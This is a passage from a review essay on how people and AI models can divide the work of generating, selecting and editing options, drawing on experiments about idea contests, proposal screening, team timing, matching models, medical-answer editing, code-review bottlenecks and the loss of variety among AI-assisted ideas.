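Boussioux and colleagues tested machine generation with human judges in *The Crowdless Future?* (2024). They ran a contest for business ideas that reduce waste, which attracted 125 people, and used GPT-4 under human guidance to produce competing ideas. Three hundred people judged a total of 234 ideas. The judges found the human ideas more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries, but rated the AI-assisted ideas higher for feasibility, value and overall quality. GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it to make each idea different from its previous ones.

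*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse arrangement, in which people generate and AI helps select. 228 evaluators screened 48 human-written proposals for early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons. Both groups with AI advice screened better than the people working alone, as measured against later in-depth reviews by experts. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the advice more often but didn't improve their decisions, and may have led them to reject more of the promising proposals.

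That experiment suggests that a person who signs off on a machine's rejections is a weak safeguard, especially if the machine also explains them. It tested only advice, so it doesn't show what would happen if the machine decided by itself.

In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave both roles to AI. One copy of GPT-4 proposed a solution, and another scored the solution's creativity from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. They continued until the evaluator gave a 10, usually after about four exchanges. The problems were bad cafeteria food, disruptive staff parties and wasted water. Trained judges rated 1,212 solutions from these pairs, single AI systems, AI pairs without separate roles, and 102 pairs of people.

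Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity in all three tasks, and beat the single AI system in two. Separate roles had little effect on creativity, but the pairs that had them produced the most useful ideas for saving water. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from repeated revision, which a single user could also ask for.

The evaluator in this experiment asked for changes to one idea and never chose among several, so the result is only weak evidence about machine selection. The human pairs took part in December 2023 for £7 each, and people with a stake in the problem might have done better.

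In Hu and colleagues' experiment, drawings got worse over 15 rounds when GPT-5 worked without people, while the ideas in Luan and colleagues' study improved over about four exchanges. The drawings had to get closer to a fixed target, so every misjudged change could move them further away, whereas an idea for saving water can change in many ways and still be good.

### Before or after the choice?

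The timing of AI help can matter as much as who provides it. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 148 three-student teams to different schedules of access to DeepSeek V3.2. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into a creative and feasible product. Teams spent 15 minutes generating ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review.

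Some teams could use the model only while generating ideas, and others only while choosing among them. Both groups made roughly 14 or 15 requests per team. Four people with experience in innovation or industrial design rated every proposal without knowing when the team had access to the model, and each team's score was the average rating of its proposals.

| When the team had the model | Average rating | Ideas written down before choosing | Proposals submitted | Final text that existed before choosing |
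|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |
| While generating | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| While choosing | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |

Teams with early access scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than teams with late access. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen team with early access would beat a randomly chosen team with late access about 67% of the time. Late access led to 73% more proposals than having no AI, but no detectable gain in average quality.

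Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of ideas teams had to choose from. Teams with early access had about 20 and discarded most of them. Teams with late access reached the choosing stage with four, then used the model to look for more. They devoted 29% of their requests to new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had the model throughout, even though both groups had the same instructions at that stage.

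The late ideas also got less scrutiny. Only the team member who made a request could see the model's reply, and teams with late access more often copied text into the final proposal without sharing it in the team's chat. This may have been sensible, because with only a few minutes left, comparing a new idea with the old ones takes time away from developing any of them.

A larger pool of ideas could improve the ones selected. If quality follows a bell curve, the best two of four ideas average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 1.64. Using the researchers' estimate of how much the ideas varied, this difference amounts to 0.46 rating points, close to the observed gain of 0.49 over teams without AI.

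But this assumes that teams could identify their best ideas perfectly. With a judge accuracy of 0.5, the larger pool would add only about 0.23 points. The rest of the gain would have to come from something else, such as better ideas from the model or more time to develop them. The teams may not have judged accurately, since proposals that started before the choosing stage were rated no higher than those that started after it.

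The researchers had told the teams that quantity would count, though less than creativity and feasibility, and members of the ten best-scoring teams earned a bonus. Teams therefore had good reason to submit more proposals, but the main measure did not count quantity. If each proposal earned just 0.1 extra points, teams with late access would clearly beat teams without AI, and at 0.46 points they would catch up with the early-access teams.

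Average quality may also be the wrong measure for a company that will build only one product. The best proposal from a team with late access scored 0.43 points higher than the best from a team without AI. Some of that gap is luck, because teams with late access averaged 3.6 proposals and teams without AI averaged 2.1, and the highest of several noisy ratings usually rises with the number of ratings. A company that can reliably find the best proposal might still be happy with late access. Early access kept a smaller lead over no AI on this measure, 0.22 points, which could be due to chance.

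Ten AI models also scored the proposals. Their scores showed no difference between early and late access, though they were higher for teams with AI than for teams without it. The models' scores fell less than people's did when a team submitted many proposals, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. A company relying on the models would have concluded that timing doesn't matter. The human raters are an imperfect standard too, since they agreed only modestly with one another, but the gap appeared whichever rater the researchers left out.

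The evidence for the timing effect is decent but not overwhelming. The effect passed the statistical correction that the researchers had chosen in advance but narrowly failed two stricter ones. The two groups also used assistants with different instructions, because the model was told to produce many ideas in the first stage and to refine them in the second. Every team chose at the same point in the session, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using AI before choosing from the effect of using it early. Either way, the practical advice is to get the AI's options before narrowing the list.

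### A wide search or a careful one?

Machines can look through far more options than people, but they may judge each one less accurately. Liang (2025) works out when the wider search makes up for the lower accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*. Her example is a dating platform where an AI imitation of each user talks to imitations of the others, but the same mathematics could apply to hiring or looking for a house.

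In the model, each person is a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each attribute that matters. The user is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is spread evenly through it, and people closer to the user are better matches. A user who meets m people can see exactly how close each one is. The platform can compare the user with everybody, but its measurement of each attribute has a random error with standard deviation σ for both people in the comparison.

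With a single attribute, the best of m meetings is on average 1/(m + 1) away from the user. The platform can do no better than find someone whose imitation matches the user's perfectly. The real person will still be some distance away, because the match comes partly from errors that happen to cancel the true difference. When σ is small, this distance is about

2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

With σ = 0.05, the platform's average distance is 0.056. Meeting 16 people gives an average distance of 1/17, or 0.059, and meeting 17 gives 1/18, or 0.056, which is very slightly better than the platform. So the platform is better only for people who can meet at most 16 others, even if it has infinitely many users. With twice the error, meeting eight people is enough to do better than the platform.

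The formula for choosing among drafts puts no upper limit on quality, so a less accurate judge can always catch up by looking at more options. A person with an accuracy of 0.8 who reads four drafts gains 0.82σ, where σ is now the spread in quality, and a machine with an accuracy of 0.4 matches that by scoring about 32. In Liang's model, by contrast, nothing can be better than a perfect match, and the machine's errors keep it from reliably finding one. A larger pool therefore stops helping, although a more accurate machine would still help.

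More attributes make the machine's task harder. Liang proves that with enough attributes, meeting just two people beats any search by the platform. In a simulation with σ² = 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, this happened with about 150 or more attributes.

This result favors human judgment, but only slightly. With k attributes, a random person is on average k/(k + 1) away from the user, and choosing the closer of two people shortens this distance by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)). For 150 attributes, the distance falls only from 0.993 to 0.990, because almost everybody is about equally far from the user. The theorem is also less relevant if a few attributes decide most of the outcome, or if many of them can be predicted from a few others.

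When few attributes matter, combining the platform's search with the user's own works well. Suppose the platform with σ = 0.05 shortlists two people from a very large pool, and the user meets both and picks the closer one. With one attribute, the average distance is about 0.033, compared with 0.056 for the platform's own choice and 0.333 for the better of two strangers. When there are very many attributes, Liang expects such shortlists to add little, because the people on them are hardly closer than strangers.

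This suggests letting a machine discard AI drafts that break a clear requirement, such as by exceeding a word limit or omitting a section, and having a person read the few that remain. The machine is less useful for shortlisting letters that need to sound like their sender.

### When does human editing stop helping?

A person can also edit an option instead of choosing it as it is. *HealthBench* (OpenAI, 2025) tested whether editing helps by scoring answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. On average, physicians improved answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not those from its April 2025 models. Answers that physicians wrote without AI scored lower than the ones they edited.

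This can happen even if the editor's skill stays the same, because when fewer drafts are flawed, there are fewer to correct and more to spoil. Suppose an editor corrects half of all flawed drafts and spoils 5% of good ones. If 30% of drafts are flawed, the editor fixes 15 out of 100 drafts and spoils 3.5. If only 5% are flawed, the editor fixes 2.5 and spoils almost 5. Editing breaks even when about one draft in 11 is flawed.

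Doctors may still have something to add despite the physicians' result. The physicians were writing chatbot answers, which is not their usual work, and a score that counts how many criteria an answer meets can favour long, thorough answers. A few important corrections can also be lost in an average when many other changes are harmless or slightly harmful. A physician who removes one dangerous recommendation may be worth having even if the average score stays the same.

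Editors could reduce the harm by changing only what they can show to be wrong. They would then leave good drafts alone more often, but they would also leave unfixed the problems they suspect but can't prove.

Improving a draft and judging it also seem to be partly separate skills. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which students rated design proposals by GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Students with more expertise and creative ability made better revisions, but students who judged the AI's proposals more accurately did not. A company therefore can't assume that the people who are best at judging drafts will also be best at improving them.

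### Review as a bottleneck

When AI makes output easy to generate, there may not be enough people to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled.

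Because the number of active developers also grew, total proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

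Since the total tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold, much more than their percentage did. The number that a person commented on in writing grew by about two thirds, so people did more careful reviewing than before but covered a smaller part of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

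The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If each reviewer had spent the same total time as before, they would have spent a little over a quarter as long on a typical line.

Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or human review had never caught much. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands, and defects found later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that AI-written changes in open-source projects needed traceable fixes more often than human ones.

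The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and it didn't assign the tools at random, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. Other organizations are short of reviewers too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub, a site for sharing code. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

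Developers disagree about how much people should review AI-generated code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to faster work and another that wants a person involved at every step. The company StrongDM tells its coding agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Both positions treat all code alike, which seems like a mistake. A company with too few reviewers could decide in advance which changes need human review, such as those that affect payments or personal data, and give reviewers enough time to read them. If it leaves the decision to overloaded reviewers, many will approve changes without reading them properly, and the records will still show that a person checked the code.

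### Variety across many users

An arrangement that works for each user can still be bad for users as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another.

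Later work found the same problem in other tasks. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without AI was unique, but 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In the studies Holzner and colleagues pooled, AI help lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, about three times as much as it raised creativity.

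Individual users can't easily notice this. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues discuss, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were more alike with ChatGPT. A user with four quite different drafts may not know that thousands of others received the same four.

Whether the loss matters depends on how many results somebody will compare. Suppose AI help raises the average quality of contest entries by 0.27 standard deviations and narrows their spread by 20%. The best of four entries would then average 1.09 standard deviations above the old mean, slightly better than the 1.03 without AI. The best of 100 would average 2.28, clearly worse than the 2.51 without AI. The example shows how every contestant can be right to use AI while the organizer ends up with a worse winner, although the 20% is invented and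 ideas can become more similar without becoming more equal in quality.

Machine selection could make the problem worse. People who choose from the same drafts according to their own tastes will at least choose different ones, but many will end up with the same draft if they all let the same model choose.

The loss of variety isn't inevitable. In an experiment by Youngblood and colleagues, networks of people, AI systems or both rewrote one another's stories. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories, but the mixed networks overtook them in later rounds, probably because the AI systems kept discarding what they received while people preserved parts of it. Using several models also helped somewhat. A simple precaution for a team is to have everyone write down a few ideas before anyone opens the chatbot, then add the AI's ideas before choosing.

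### Which arrangement suits which task?

Letting machines both generate and select makes most sense when a reliable test can check the result and mistakes are easy to undo. For example, if a program that converts file formats has thorough tests, the system can try hundreds of versions without anyone having to read them all.

The value of a human check depends on how serious an error would be, how many errors the check catches, and how long it takes. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each answer and catches 55% of the wrong ones. The reviewer spends about six hours for each error caught. That time is well spent if the error is a wrong dose of medicine, but not if it is a clumsy sentence in an internal memo. Sending the reviewer only the system's least certain answers can save time, but errors in its high-confidence answers then go unchecked.

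Machine screening of human work is attractive when there are far more submissions than anyone can read. Its worst mistake is rejecting good proposals, because nobody sees them again. An organization can estimate how many good proposals it is losing by having people read a random sample of the rejects without seeing the machine's verdict or reasons.

A person should choose when their own taste matters most and the options are short enough to read. The sender of a birthday message is the best judge of whether it sounds right, and can compare four drafts in a minute. If readers' taste matters more, as with a novel or an advertisement, some of those readers should choose instead.

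People should do both the generating and the selecting when readers care that a person wrote the text, or when the author works out what to think by writing it. A scientist who lets a model draft the interpretation of an experiment may get a good paragraph but miss a flaw they would have noticed while writing it.

Many tasks mix these conditions, so it can help to divide the selection between machine and user. For the four summaries of a research paper, a machine could compare each claim with the paper and show the relevant passages, while the user decides which summary suits the intended reader. The user would still have to correct the chosen summary, since all four contained errors.
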